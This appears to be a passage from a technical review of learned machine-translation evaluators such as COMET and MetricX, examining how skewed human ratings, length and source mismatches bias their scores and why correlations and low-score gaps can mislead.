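Behnke and colleagues point out that the Romanian–English data contain many fluent translations that are plainly wrong, which a model can detect only by comparing them with the source. This fits the idea that an evaluator learns to check the source when its training ratings include enough translations that fail that check. But the language pairs differ in other ways, so the comparison does not prove this explanation.

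The human raters also scored fluent mistranslations too high. One of the paper's authors, a native German speaker, checked 1,000 English–German test translations and marked 145 as fluent but wrong in meaning. The instructions called for scores below 70 for such translations, but more than half had received over 70, and the average was 81. An evaluator that gives these translations 81 agrees with its raters, so it does not overestimate the translations in the sense used here, but its score is still too high for anyone who cares about meaning.

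Other evaluators and datasets give similar results. *Poor Man's Quality Estimation* (2023) describes a model that predicts BLEU, a score based on how many words and phrases a translation shares with a reference. Its predictions correlated with BLEU at 0.555 when it was given only the translation, 0.553 with only the source and 0.565 with both, so adding the second text improved the predictions very little. BLEU is not a human judgement, but the model could equally have learned to compare the source with the translation.

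In the 2024 WMT evaluation of metrics, researchers included evaluators with deliberately incomplete input as a check. *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (2025) ranks the one that saw only the translation between 6th and 16th, depending on how agreement with human scores is measured. The one that saw only the source sentence came 25th on three of the four measures, as expected, because it gives every translation of a sentence the same score. *Guardians of the Machine Translation Meta-Evaluation* (Perrella et al., 2024), which introduced these limited evaluators, warns that leading evaluators may also rely on accidental patterns in their training data.

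### Pairing translations with the wrong source

The most direct way to check whether an evaluator uses the source sentence is to replace that sentence with a different one. Sun and colleagues shuffled the source sentences in their test sets. They report that they changed every HTER label to 1.0, the worst score, and that the correlation between predictions and labels then fell close to zero. They conclude that the models give high scores to fluent translations whether or not they match the source.

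There is a problem with this calculation. The Pearson correlation they used is

$$\rho=\frac{\operatorname{cov}(\hat{y},y)}{\sigma_{\hat{y}}\,\sigma_{y}}$$

If every label *y* is 1.0, the covariance and σ<sub>y</sub> are both zero, so the correlation is zero divided by zero, which is undefined. Yet Sun and colleagues report values from −0.036 to 0.047, so the labels in their calculation must have varied somehow.

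The meaning of a near-zero correlation depends on how the test pairs were labelled. If the test sets mixed correct pairs with mismatched ones labelled 1.0, it would mean that the model failed to tell them apart, as Sun and colleagues conclude. But if each translation kept its original label, a model that judged only the translation would have made the same predictions as before and kept its original correlation of 0.42 to 0.70. A fall to zero would then mean that changing the source had changed the predictions a lot. The average predicted score for the mismatched pairs would have shown which explanation is right, but the paper reports only correlations.

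Huang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Translation Quality Estimation with Bias Mitigation*, designed a version that avoids this problem. They sort the test pairs by human score, take them two at a time and swap their sources, leaving each translation with its original score. All the pairs are now mismatched, but the scores still vary. A high correlation with these scores is a bad sign, because the model can get it only from features of the separate texts. Huang and colleagues think that models learn such features first because their encoders were trained mostly on text in one language at a time, and a few thousand ratings are not enough to teach them to compare meanings across languages.

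*Source-Free MT Evaluation Is Not MT Evaluation* (Gain, Appicharla and Ekbal, 2026) tested evaluators that see a reference as well as the source. The experiment took 6,902 good translations in 14 directions and replaced either the source or the reference with one from another example.

| Evaluator | Original score | Wrong source | Wrong reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMET (higher is better) | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.45 |
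| XCOMET-XXL (higher is better) | 0.85 | 0.44 | 0.24 |
| MetricX-24 (lower is better) | 3.2 | 12.5 | 15.6 |

COMET's scores barely change when it is given the wrong source, which suggests that random sentences scored low mainly because they didn't match the reference. When the reference contains the same mistake as the translation, COMET will probably miss it.

The two newer evaluators react strongly to a wrong source, so not every model that works without a reference has this weakness. CometKiwi scored unrelated sentences at 0.33 to 0.45 and real translations at about 0.79. Human translators wrote the unrelated sentences, so poor fluency can't explain the low scores, which must come from the mismatch with the source. The claim by Sun and colleagues that QE models cannot judge meaning effectively is therefore too strong for current models. But a completely unrelated sentence is an easy case.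 These swaps do not test smaller errors, such as a dropped "not", that leave a translation matching nearly all of its source.

### Searching a large pool

An evaluator may make a mistake so rarely that it hardly affects an ordinary test, but a search for the highest score can still find it. Kocyigit, Lee and Wijaya (2022), in *Better Quality Estimation for Low Resource Corpus Mining*, encountered this problem when they used quality estimation (QE) models for corpus mining, which means finding sentences in two large collections that are translations of each other. The QE model scores each source sentence with every candidate, and the candidate with the highest score is selected.

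Quality estimation (QE) models gave some simple sentences scores close to 1 whatever the source was. A date such as "June 10 1981" sometimes scored highest for thousands of different source sentences. In a test where each sentence had exactly one correct partner, a standard QE model trained on 7,000 ratings per language pair found the right one only 7% of the time for English–German, 5% for English–Chinese, 12% for Nepali–English and 20% for Sinhala–English.

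Kocyigit and colleagues blame the ratings. Every rated pair consisted of a source and a machine translation of it, so the model never saw a good sentence paired with an unrelated source. Translation systems also rarely get a date wrong, so dates nearly always had top ratings. The model could learn to give dates high scores without learning to check that they were correct. Performance rose sharply when they added mismatched pairs with a score of zero, which supports their explanation.

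Reversion to the mean can't explain these scores, because a score near 1 is well above the mean. The dates are more like the specks in the age photographs, a familiar feature that raises the score in an unfamiliar setting.

Searching makes the problem much worse because it picks the candidate with the highest score. Suppose an evaluator is accurate except that it gives a near-perfect score to one unrelated sentence in 1,000. The mistake would be easy to miss in a random sample of unrelated sentences. But if the mistakes are independent, a search through 1,000 unrelated candidates has a 63% chance of including at least one (1 − 0.999<sup>1000</sup>), and a search through 10,000 is almost certain to. Mistakes on dates are even worse because they are not independent. A single date that scores near 1 with every source can spoil the results of thousands of searches.

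The same thing can happen when developers use an evaluator to choose among many candidate translations, or to train a translation system. Zouhar, Chen and colleagues cite an experiment by Yan and colleagues (2023) in which a system trained to score well on COMET learned to produce "universal translations", made-up sentences that COMET scored highly regardless of the source. Few such sentences would appear in a test set of ordinary translations, but training for a high score steers a system toward them.

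### An unfamiliar subject

Sometimes the output is an ordinary translation on a subject new to the evaluator. In *Fine-Tuned Machine Translation Metrics Struggle in Unseen Domains*, Zouhar, Ding and colleagues (2024) had experts with medical experience rate translations of biomedical abstracts, collecting about 25,000 judgements of 21 systems in 11 translation directions. Of these translations, 72% had no errors, compared with 45% in the 2022 WMT data, but the ones with errors were worse, with an average MQM penalty of 7.6 instead of 4.1.

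Zouhar, Ding and colleagues measured how much each evaluator improved on simple formulas such as BLEU, which learn nothing from ratings. They did not compare an evaluator's correlations on the WMT and biomedical sets directly because one set may be harder to rank than the other. Evaluators trained on WMT ratings, including COMET, improved on the formulas much less for biomedical text than for WMT text. Evaluators that used similar encoders but no ratings did not show this gap, so it probably comes from training on the ratings. COMET was still the most accurate evaluator on biomedical text. Training it on 1,000 biomedical ratings raised its correlation with the experts from 0.287 to 0.313, and training it on 6,000 raised it to 0.328.

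These results concern ranking, so they do not show that COMET's scores were too high. The study used Kendall's τ, which compares how often the evaluator and the experts put two translations in the same order with how often they put them in opposite orders. Adding 20 points to every COMET score would leave τ unchanged. A lower τ could come from overrating poor translations, underrating good ones or making more random errors. Distinguishing these would require comparing the scores themselves on a common scale.

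## What happens to an evaluator's scores when its training ratings are skewed?

Most studies report only how well an evaluator's scores correlate with human scores, but a few report the scores themselves. For example, Sun and colleagues counted how often their BERT model predicted that a translation was bad, meaning that its HTER was above 0.3. They had trained the model on 13,400 English–German translations, most of them with an HTER below 0.1. In the test set of about 1,000 translations, 15.8% were bad, but the model predicted that only 2.3% were. It identified only 14.5% of the bad translations.

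About 158 translations needed heavy editing. The model flagged only about 23 translations in total, and nearly all of them were among the 158. It had evidently learned to recognise some bad translations, but it predicted a high HTER only when the evidence was very strong, as expected of a model that has learned that bad translations are rare. A user who lowered the cut-off to 0.2 would probably catch more of the bad translations, but with some false alarms.

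Sun and colleagues report these figures for one model and one test set. They did not retrain the model on balanced ratings, so the result does not show how much of the problem comes from the skew. Shrinkage would narrow the range of the model's predictions even if the ratings were balanced.

### Retraining COMET on part of the ratings

Zouhar, Chen and colleagues removed either the lowest or the highest quarter of the scores for one translation direction, left the other directions unchanged, and trained a new COMET model on the remaining scores. They then had each model score the same translations.

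| Ratings removed before training | Average score, English–German | Average score, English–Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.770 | 0.770 |
| Lowest quarter of English–German | 0.790 | 0.770 |
| Highest quarter of English–German | 0.765 | 0.764 |
| Lowest quarter of English–Chinese | 0.783 | 0.789 |
| Highest quarter of English–Chinese | 0.772 | 0.751 |

Removing the low ratings from the training data raised the average score for the same direction by about 0.02, while removing the high ratings lowered it by 0.005 for German and 0.019 for Chinese. Both versions lost a quarter of the data, so that loss can't explain why the scores moved in opposite directions. This is the most direct evidence that the label distribution itself changes an evaluator's scores.

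The small drop for German is probably due in part to how high the German ratings already are. If a set of ratings has mean *m* and someone removes a quarter of them with mean *q*, the mean of the rest is

$$m + \frac{m-q}{3}$$

English–German ratings in the WMT data average 0.84 on a scale with a maximum of 1, so removing the top quarter can lower the mean by at most 0.053. Removing the bottom quarter can shift the mean further. If those ratings averaged 0.60, for example, the mean would rise by 0.08. English–Chinese ratings average 0.78, so removing their top quarter could lower the mean by more than it could for English–German.

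Zouhar, Chen and colleagues report only averages, so their experiment does not show whether poor translations gained the most. A rise of 0.020 in the average could mean that every translation gained 0.020, or that the worst tenth gained 0.2 and the rest did not change. The theory predicts something closer to the second. They also don't compare the retrained models' scores with human scores, so the rise may not be overestimation. If the original model scored these translations too low, the retrained one could be more accurate.

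The intervention also differs from ordinary skew in two ways. Removing the lowest quarter leaves no low scores for that direction, whereas real data usually contain a few. But the model still learned from poor translations in all the other directions, which may have limited the damage.

**Effects on the other direction.** Removing the low Chinese ratings raised the German average by 0.013, about two-thirds of the effect on Chinese. Removing the low German ratings did not change the Chinese average. Removing the high German ratings lowered the Chinese average by 0.006, slightly more than it lowered the German average, and removing the high Chinese ratings raised the German average by 0.002. Zouhar, Chen and colleagues call the effect inconsistent. They report one figure per model and don't show how much it varies between training runs, so differences of a few thousandths may be luck, though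 the rise of 0.013 is harder to dismiss. If that rise is real, an evaluator's scores for German depend partly on which Chinese translations people rated.

### The same translations with a different year

In another experiment, Zouhar, Chen and colleagues kept all the ratings but wrote the year of the contest in front of each translation. In the training data, translations marked 2019 had an average human score of 0.721, those marked 2020 had 0.735 and those marked 2021 had 0.749. The researchers then put each of these years in front of the same test translations. The average predicted score was 0.737 with 2019, 0.744 with 2020 and 0.749 with 2021.

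Only the year changed, so the differences can't come from the quality of the translations. The model had learned a typical score for each year and used it. The training averages differed by 0.028 and the predictions by 0.012, so a little under half of the difference carried over.

Zouhar, Chen and colleagues also tried years missing from the training data and say the model extrapolated the upward trend. The scores are only weak evidence of this: 0.747 for both 2022 and 2023, 0.739 for 2024 and 0.747 for 2025.

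An evaluator can recognise groups of translations by language, subject or style, even though real translations aren't labelled by year, and each group may have its own typical score in the training data. Zouhar, Chen and colleagues suggest that someone could raise a COMET score by making a biomedical translation look like news. Even when its training ratings are skewed overall, an evaluator can therefore learn low typical scores for some groups, and it may score good work in those groups too low.

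### Long translations without errors

Long translations are one such group, since they seldom get a perfect MQM score. *Penalizing Length* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this affects the reference-free version of MetricX-24, the predecessor of MetricX-25.

They used English documents that professional translators had put into ten languages by post-editing, often rewriting the text completely. They took the first five segments of each document, of one or two sentences each, and built five passages of continuous text. The first passage contained segment 1, the second contained segments 1 and 2, and so on up to all five. They treated the translations as free of errors, so the score should have stayed the same as the passage grew.

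MetricX-24's score fell in about 80% of the 472 documents when the passage grew from one segment to five. The average drop was between 4.0 and 8.0 points on a scale of 0 to 100, depending on the language. A minor error lowers the score by 4 points on this scale and a major one by 20, so the average drop was equivalent to one or two minor errors. Five other evaluators showed the same pattern.

| Evaluator | How it produces a score | Average drop, by language |
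|---|---|---|
| MetricX-24 | Predicts a score, trained on human ratings | 4.0–8.0 |
| CometKiwi | Predicts a score, trained on human ratings | 1.5–5.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 | Lists errors, fine-tuned for the task | 1.7–5.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Lists errors, given a few examples | 1.8–8.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Lists errors, given a few examples | 2.5–9.3 |
| Qwen3 8B | Lists errors, given a few examples | 5.4–13.5 |

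Nobody rated these passages for errors, so the translations may have contained a few minor ones. The five-segment passage has four more segments than the first one. If one of those four contained a minor error, the passage would deserve to lose 4 points, and if two did, 8 points. Errors are unlikely to be that common in careful professional work, but they could explain part of the drop.

Zhang and colleagues attribute MetricX's drop to the training data. They joined neighbouring segments from WMT's MQM data into blocks of up to 500, 1,000 or 2,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). As the blocks got longer, a smaller share had a perfect human score, and MetricX also predicted perfect scores less often. This skew is the reverse of the one in the previous examples. Most long texts have errors, so an uncertain model scores the clean ones too low.

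To test the explanation, they retrained the model to predict error density, which is the MQM penalty divided by the length of the text:

$$\text{density}=\frac{\text{penalty}}{\text{length}}$$

The researchers retrained the model to predict density, which is the penalty divided by the text's length, and then multiplied each prediction by the length to recover an ordinary penalty. In human ratings, density hardly varies with length, so short and long texts have similar training targets. The retrained model's scores still fell beyond three segments, but by less than before. On standard WMT tests of agreement with human rankings, the retrained model was slightly better than the old one for single sentences and up to 1.5 points worse for the longest blocks.

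The partial improvement supports the explanation, but only indirectly, because Zhang and colleagues changed the number the model predicts without changing the mix of examples. Adding long, error-free translations to the training data would have tested the role of the skew more directly.

The results for the other evaluators also suggest a second cause. Llama, Qwen and Gemini 2.5 Pro learned to score from a few examples in a prompt, not from thousands of human ratings, but their scores still dropped, and Qwen's dropped more than MetricX's. This is probably because they sometimes report errors that aren't there. Each new sentence gives them another chance to do so, and the penalties add up. MetricX could have the same problem in addition to the skew.

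Zhang and colleagues rejected one other explanation, that the model was too small to distinguish length from quality, because they found no improvement across three sizes of MetricX-24. But they tested this on a different task, in which the evaluator chose between a shorter and a longer translation of the same source. Two professional annotators had judged the translations in each of the 1,759 pairs equally good. MetricX chose the shorter one 54% of the time, where 50% would be neutral. That preference is so small that the comparison is weak evidence about what causes the much clearer drop in the growing passages.

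The length penalty also depended on how clear the evidence was. When Zhang and colleagues inserted a major error into the first segment, MetricX's score changed less as correct segments followed. A minor error made little difference. This fits the earlier calculation, in which the typical training score had little influence when the evidence was strong.

### Excellent paragraphs with mediocre scores

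Evaluators underrated the best translations in the 2025 WMT contest, where most of the texts were paragraphs. Kanojia and colleagues took the translation that people had rated highest for each of 1,409 paragraphs in seven language pairs. Human scores for these translations averaged 94.2 out of 100, with averages by language pair ranging from 83.4 for English–Icelandic to 98.9 for English–Chinese. They then scored the same translations with MetricX-24 and xCOMET, a relative of COMET that also marks errors in the text.

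MetricX's averages ranged from 4.0 to 8.3 on a scale where 0 is best and 25 is worst. The overall average was 6.1, equivalent to about one major and one minor MQM error per paragraph. Human annotators of the same WMT data marked 0.72 errors per paragraph. xCOMET marked 6.77, more than nine times as many, and often labeled errors major or critical when people had labeled them minor. Its average quality score was between 0.45 and 0.58 out of 1. That score is weak evidence on its own because xCOMET's scale may not match the human one, but the error counts are directly comparable.

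The human scores are probably a little too high, because anyone who picks the top-rated translation out of many will sometimes pick one that got a lenient rating. But leniency is unlikely to explain a ninefold difference in error counts.

Kanojia and colleagues did not test why the evaluators were so harsh. Two obvious possible causes are the length penalty and shrinkage, which lowers the scores of excellent translations and raises those of poor ones. The difficult 2025 texts may also have contributed, if the evaluators associate difficult sources with bad translations.

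The same study shows that MetricX can score excellent translations too low and still favour weaker ones. Kanojia and colleagues used it to choose among up to 26 machine translations of each document in the 2026 contest, and people later rated the choices. When MetricX chose a translation by a large general model, GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, people rated it within two points of the strongest contest systems on the same text. When it chose one by a smaller model built for translation, people rated it 14 to 17 points below those systems. The general models had usually translated those documents too, so better candidates were probably available.

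Skewed ratings may not have caused the bad choices. As in corpus mining, the search for the highest score may have found candidates that the evaluator happened to overrate. Kanojia and colleagues also warn that developers may have tuned some translation models on similar evaluators. But the choices do show that an evaluator can score translations too low on average and still overrate the ones it selects.

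### Training on one level of quality

One study seems to show that the mix of ratings matters little. In *Crosslingual Optimized Metric for Translation Assessment of Indian Languages*, Ahsan, Mujadia and colleagues (2025) collected about a million human ratings of translations from English and Hindi into 13 Indian languages. They averaged the ratings for each translation, which gave them about 220,000 rated translations for training COMTAIL, a version of COMET.

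They then divided the training data into three bands. The "good" band contained human translations and the output of Google, Microsoft and a recent system of their own. The "bad" band contained the output of an older system and human translations they damaged by inserting, deleting or replacing a fifth of the words at random. The middle band contained everything else, including GPT-3.5's translations. They trained further copies of COMET, each on a single band, and measured each copy's agreement with human scores using Kendall's τ.

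| Test translations | Trained on good | Trained on middle | Trained on bad | Trained on all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| Middle | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| Bad | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| All | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.51 |

On the full test set, the three models scored almost the same, with the one trained only on "good" translations slightly behind. All three scored below the model trained on all 200,000 translations, but they also had less data. The good band contained 87,000 translations, the middle band 69,000 and the bad band 44,000.

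Another experiment helps separate the two effects. Ahsan and colleagues trained COMET on random samples of the whole dataset and got 0.47 with 20,000 translations, 0.48 with 50,000 and 0.49 with 100,000. Training on the good band therefore gave a slightly worse result than training on a random sample less than a quarter of its size. Variety evidently helped, though the differences are small.

Training on only the good band lowered performance on bad translations more for models that had not already learned from WMT ratings. When Ahsan and colleagues started from the plain encoder, training on the good band gave 0.41 on bad translations, compared with 0.51 for training on everything. In the first comparison, the existing COMET model's earlier training had probably made up for some of the missing examples. Ahsan and colleagues recommend including all levels of quality, but also say that well-translated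 examples contribute more to performance than bad ones. This is hard to see in their results, since the bad band did as well as the good one with half as many examples.

The bands are also a rough stand-in for skewed ratings because they group translations by where they came from, not by human score. Google's translations count as good even in languages that Google translates badly. Ahsan and colleagues expected little difference between the "good" and "bad" translations into Kashmiri, Sindhi and Dogri, so the good band may have contained many low-scoring translations. Random damage to words also differs from the errors in most rating data, where, as Kocyigit and colleagues point out, low scores occur only for the types of errors that translation systems tend to make.

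### Why a correlation can miss the problem

This study reports only correlations, so even with perfect bands it could not have shown whether the model trained on good translations overrated bad ones. Kendall's τ measures only how closely the evaluator's ranking matches the human one. Suppose people score four translations 90, 80, 50 and 20, and an evaluator scores them 92, 90, 85 and 80. The order is the same, so τ is a perfect 1, although the evaluator overrates the worst translation by 60 points.

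The Pearson correlation takes the size of the differences into account, but it does not change when someone multiplies all the predictions by a positive number *b* and adds a constant *a*:

$$\operatorname{corr}(a+b\hat{y},\,y)=\operatorname{corr}(\hat{y},\,y)\qquad (b>0)$$

In the earlier example with the warning sign, the evaluator trained on 50% poor examples gave scores of 34 and 76, and the one trained on 10% gave 68 and 88. Multiplying the first pair of scores by about 0.476 and adding 51.8 gives the second pair. On any test set, the two evaluators therefore have exactly the same correlation with human scores, whether Pearson's or Kendall's, even though the first gives poor outputs an average of 42 and the second gives them 72. An evaluator trained on 2% poor examples would also have the same correlation, with an average of 86 for poor outputs.

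The BERT model that missed 85% of the bad translations had a correlation of 0.423, and Sun and colleagues considered their models competitive with the best of the time. That correlation doesn't show that the model hardly ever predicted a bad score. Similarly, when COMTAIL's correlation on bad translations falls from 0.51 to 0.46, the model is sorting them less well, but its average score for them could have risen, fallen or stayed the same.

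Average error does depend on the level of the scores, but it can be nearly as uninformative when most translations in the test set are good. Zouhar, Chen and colleagues ran COMET with less precise numbers (8 bits instead of 32) to see whether this would save computing time. For English–German, the average score rose from 0.822 to 0.852 and the rank correlation with human scores fell from 0.274 to 0.109, so the model had lost much of its ability to tell good translations from bad. The average error rose only from 10.4 to 10.8 points, probably because most of the translations were good and a model that scored nearly everything high was therefore seldom far wrong.

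## Does a gap on low-rated items prove that the evaluator is biased?

A gap on low-rated items is not enough to show that skewed ratings have made an evaluator lenient. An evaluator will almost always give higher scores than people did to the translations that people scored lowest. Because of shrinkage, an imperfect evaluator tends to overrate translations at the bottom of the human scale and underrate those at the top, even when it is calibrated and its training ratings were evenly balanced.

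### Sorting by human score and sorting by prediction

In the earlier example of the warning sign, outputs deserved either 20 or 90. A model trained on equal numbers of each gave 34 to outputs with the sign and 76 to outputs without it. This is how it would score 1,000 new outputs with the same mix:

| Outputs | Model gives 34 | Model gives 76 | Average prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 poor (human score 20) | 400 | 100 | 42 |
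| 500 good (human score 90) | 100 | 400 | 68 |
| Average human score | 34 | 76 | |

The model's scores exactly match the average human scores in each column. Outputs it scored at 34 have an average human score of 34, and those it scored at 76 average 76. The model looks biased along the rows, however, because it overrates poor outputs by 22 points and underrates good ones by the same amount.

The model trained on 10% poor examples overrates poor outputs by 52 points. Skew accounts for 30 of those points, and the other 22 would remain if the training data were balanced. Testing one model on low-rated outputs measures only the total. Isolating the effect of skew requires running the test on two models that differ only in their training mix.

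Let *f* be the predicted score and *y* the human one. Calibration means that E[*y*|*f*] = *f*. The test on low-rated outputs assumes the reverse, E[*f*|*y*] = *y*. To see why an imperfect model can't satisfy both, expand the mean squared error:

$$E[(y-f)^2]=E[y^2]-2E[yf]+E[f^2]$$

If the model is calibrated, the human score *y* averages *f* among outputs with the same prediction *f*, so E[*yf*] = E[*f*²]. If predictions also average *y* among outputs with the same human score *y*, then E[*yf*] = E[*y*²]. All three averages are then equal, so the mean squared error, E[(*y* − *f*)²], is zero and every prediction matches its human score.

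Weather forecasters have long distinguished the two directions. Murphy and Winkler (1987), in *A general framework for forecast verification*, started from how often each combination of forecast and outcome occurs, and split that distribution in two ways:

$$p(f,y)=p(f)\,p(y\mid f)=p(y)\,p(f\mid y)$$

The first is the calibration-refinement factorisation. Its conditional part, *p*(*y*|*f*), shows whether users can take a forecast at face value. The second is the likelihood-base rate factorisation, in which *p*(*f*|*y*) shows how well the forecasts separate different outcomes. An evaluator that gives every poor output 70 and every good one 90 separates them perfectly, but users can't take its 70s at face value because they all go to poor outputs.

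Tichy (2023), in *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma*, illustrates the problem with a supermarket that forecasts the daily sales of some 10,000 products. Even if the forecasts are calibrated, every product that sold nothing was over-forecast, because no forecast is below zero. Similarly, an evaluator whose scores stay between 0 and 100 can't underrate a translation that people gave 0. The right average forecast for a given outcome also depends on what sales are usual. Selling ten cars in a day is probably far above a small luxury dealer's forecast, while selling ten bottles of orange juice is probably well below a supermarket's.

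Judging forecasts by their performance on extreme outcomes can favour the worse forecaster. In *Forecaster's Dilemma*, Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) simulated 10,000 outcomes with a standard deviation of 1. One forecaster knew everything that could be known in advance, and an "extremist" added 2.5 to each of that forecaster's predictions. Over all outcomes, the average error was 0.64 for the first forecaster and 2.51 for the extremist. Among roughly the highest 5% of outcomes, the extremist's average error was lower, at 1.16 compared with 1.35. The reversal disappeared when the advance information was good enough.

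Subtracting points from every score is an evaluator's equivalent of the extremist's trick. If the balanced model took 22 points off each score, poor outputs would average the correct 20, but good ones would average 46 instead of 90. A developer who judges evaluators only on low-rated translations will favour harsh evaluators over accurate ones.

The same pattern appears when the true values are known. *A Systematic Bias of Machine Learning Regression Models and Its Correction* (2024) compares methods of estimating people's ages from brain scans. In two collections of scans, four of the methods overestimated the age of the youngest quarter by 6 to 10 years and underestimated that of the oldest quarter by 6 to 9 years. The paper treats this as a bias to remove, but warns that removing it can raise the overall error.

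### When the human score is the mistake

Translation quality, unlike age, is a matter of judgement, and raters make mistakes. Crone, Power and Weldon (2020), in *Quality Estimation Using Round-Trip Translation with Sentence Embeddings*, examined English–German Wikipedia translations whose human scores differed sharply from those of their own method. One source sentence listed Wakan Tanka among traditional religious beliefs before 1890. The German translation called Wakan Tanka a "Wakan Tanka Wakan Tanka", but raters scored it 87. Another translation, of a sentence about a wrestler giving up a title, kept the meaning but scored 12.7.

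Both scores are averages from at least three raters. Crone and colleagues acknowledge that the second translation may have grammatical errors. Its verb is also an odd choice, because it normally means leaving a person or place, but these flaws hardly justify a 12.7. An evaluator that gave this translation 75 would appear to overrate it by about 62 points. Crone and colleagues were looking for disagreements, so the two cases don't show how common such ratings are.

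A test on low-rated translations will include scores that are mistakenly low, like the 12.7, and leave out scores that are mistakenly high, like the 87. This distortion is larger when most outputs are good. Suppose raters give every poor output the 20 it deserves, but also give a 20 to 1% of the good outputs, which deserve a 90. If half of 1,000 outputs are poor, the group with a score of 20 contains 500 poor outputs and 5 good ones. If only 20 are poor, it contains those 20 and about 10 good ones. A perfect evaluator would average 43 on this second group and appear to overrate it by 23 points.

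Researchers in educational testing have a formula for how far to trust a single score. It comes from Kelley's *Fundamentals of Statistics* (1947), and Brennan (2012), in *Regressed Score Estimates and Inconsistencies with Classical Test Theory*, explains it. In slightly simplified notation, it is:

$$\tilde{T}=(1-R)\,\bar{X}+R\,X$$

*X* is the score someone received and *X̄* is the average for their group. *R* is the reliability of the scores, which equals the correlation between two independent scorings of the same work. The result estimates the true score, which is the average over endless repeated scorings. This is the shrinkage formula from earlier, with the human rating in place of the evaluator's evidence.

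Human ratings of translations can be unreliable. In *Evaluating Optimal Reference Translations* (2023), the correlation between pairs of raters was at first 0.33. It was 0.50 on the worst set of translations and only 0.13 on the best, probably in part because good translations differ less in quality. When annotators for *Error Span Annotation* (2024) repeated their own work after two months, their new error marks overlapped with their old ones in only 30% of cases.

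With a reliability of 0.33 and a group average of 85, a translation that one rater scored at 20 has an estimated true score of 64. Most of the rating's distance from the average would be rater error. Averaging scores from several raters raises the reliability and reduces this effect. The formula assumes a straight-line relation between true and observed scores, which is doubtful for very lopsided ratings.

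If the group average were 50, the same rating of 20 would give an estimate of 40. Brennan lists this as one drawback of such estimates, since a person has a separate estimate for each group they belong to. Learned evaluators have the same drawback, because their calibration depends on the mix of outputs.

Rater error also affects how accurate an evaluator appears. Loukina, Madnani and colleagues (2020), in *Using PRMSE to evaluate automated scoring systems*, simulated 10,000 test answers with known true scores and compared one set of automated scores with the scores from different pairs of raters. The average correlation between automated and human scores was 0.69 for pairs that tended to disagree and 0.86 for pairs that tended to agree.

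### Why predictions are less spread out than ratings

Another common check is to compare histograms. If human scores range from 10 to 100 while nearly all predictions fall between 70 and 90, the evaluator seems unwilling to use the bottom of the scale. But a calibrated evaluator produces the same picture, because the variance of the human scores has two parts:

$$\operatorname{Var}(y)=\operatorname{Var}(E[y\mid x])+E[\operatorname{Var}(y\mid x)]$$

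The first part is the variance of the best possible predictions, E[*y*|*x*]. The second part is the variation in human scores among outputs with the same model input *x*, including rater error. Unless the input fully determines the human score, the second part is above zero, so these predictions must vary less than the ratings. In the balanced example, the human scores have a variance of 1,225 and the predictions have a variance of 441. The remaining 784 is the model's mean squared error.

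This changes how to read the result from Sun and colleagues, whose BERT model predicted an HTER above 0.3 for 2.3% of test translations, when 15.8% were that bad. A calibrated model with the same correlation with the human scores, 0.423, would make predictions with only 42% of those scores' standard deviation, or 18% of their variance.

The BERT model predicted an HTER above 0.3 for 2.3% of the translations, and 15.8% actually scored above 0.3, but this difference is not evidence of bias by itself. A calibrated model's predictions would be much less spread out than the actual scores. If both followed a bell curve, 0.3 would be one standard deviation above the average for the scores and about 2.4 standard deviations above the average for the predictions. Fewer than 1% of the calibrated model's predictions would then exceed 0.3, which is less than the BERT model's 2.3%. The calculation is rough,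 because HTER scores have a long tail on the bad side and a calibrated model's predictions might exceed 0.3 more often than a bell curve implies.

One detail does hint at bias. Nearly all of the roughly 23 translations that the model predicted would score above 0.3 did have an HTER above 0.3. If most of those predictions were only just above 0.3, the model probably underestimated how much editing even these translations needed. Comparing the average prediction with the average HTER for the 23 would show whether it did, but Sun and colleagues don't report those averages.

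The missed translations are a problem for users whether the model was biased or made the best of weak evidence, but the two causes need different remedies. Rebalancing the training data can remove the part of the gap caused by skew. Removing the rest without scoring good translations too low requires better evidence.

Changing the ratings can also make an evaluator look better while its predictions stay the same. In *Speech MOS Multi-Task Learning and Rater Bias Correction*, Akrami and Gamper (2022) tested a model that predicts how people rate the quality of recorded speech on a 1-to-5 scale. They adjusted each test rater's scores using a straight line fitted to the other raters' averages. The model's typical error fell from 0.586 to 0.392, but its correlation with the ratings rose only from 77% to 80%.

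A likely reason is that fitting the line pulled inconsistent raters' scores toward the average, which narrowed their spread and brought it closer to that of the predictions. Akrami and Gamper call the result preliminary and say they would need more ratings per recording to tell whether the correction had reduced rater error.

### Four comparisons that can show bias

Grouping outputs by the evaluator's score avoids the false gap. A tester collects the outputs that the evaluator scored at about 70 and checks whether people gave them 70 on average. Random rater errors mostly cancel out because the human scores play no part in choosing the group.

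Medical researchers have disagreed about this choice. Bland and Altman (1995), in *Comparing methods of measurement*, warned against plotting the difference between a new instrument and a standard one against the standard reading. If both instruments' readings are equally spread out and have a correlation of ρ, the difference will have this correlation with the standard reading even when there is no real trend:

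$$-\sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

Their example compared blood pressure measured at the finger with the standard measurement at the arm. The difference, finger minus arm, had a correlation of −0.14 with the arm reading and +0.44 with the finger reading, so plotting the difference against each reading suggested opposite trends. They recommended plotting the difference against the average of the two readings instead.

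*Bias in Bland-Altman but not Regression Validity Analyses* (Hopkins, 2004) showed that Bland and Altman's method fails when an instrument's readings have been fitted to predict the standard. Such readings vary less than the standard does. In a simulation with no bias, the plot they recommend showed a false trend with a slope of 0.19. Predicting the standard from the instrument's reading gave a slope of 1.03, close to the correct value of 1. Sorting by prediction is a fair test of a learned evaluator because it is trained to predict human scores, whereas a finger cuff is not designed to give the best prediction of the arm reading.

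Passing this test is not enough, though. An evaluator that gives every output the average human score is calibrated and useless. Calibration on one population also says little about another. This is what happens to the evaluator trained on 10% poor examples when the mix changes:

| Evaluator's score | Average human score when 10% of outputs are poor | Average human score when 50% are poor |
|---|---|---|
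| 68 | 68 | 34 |
| 88 | 88 | 76 |

The evaluator passes when the test set is as skewed as its training data, but it fails badly when the outputs are worse overall. A test set drawn from the same contest as the training ratings usually won't reveal this failure.

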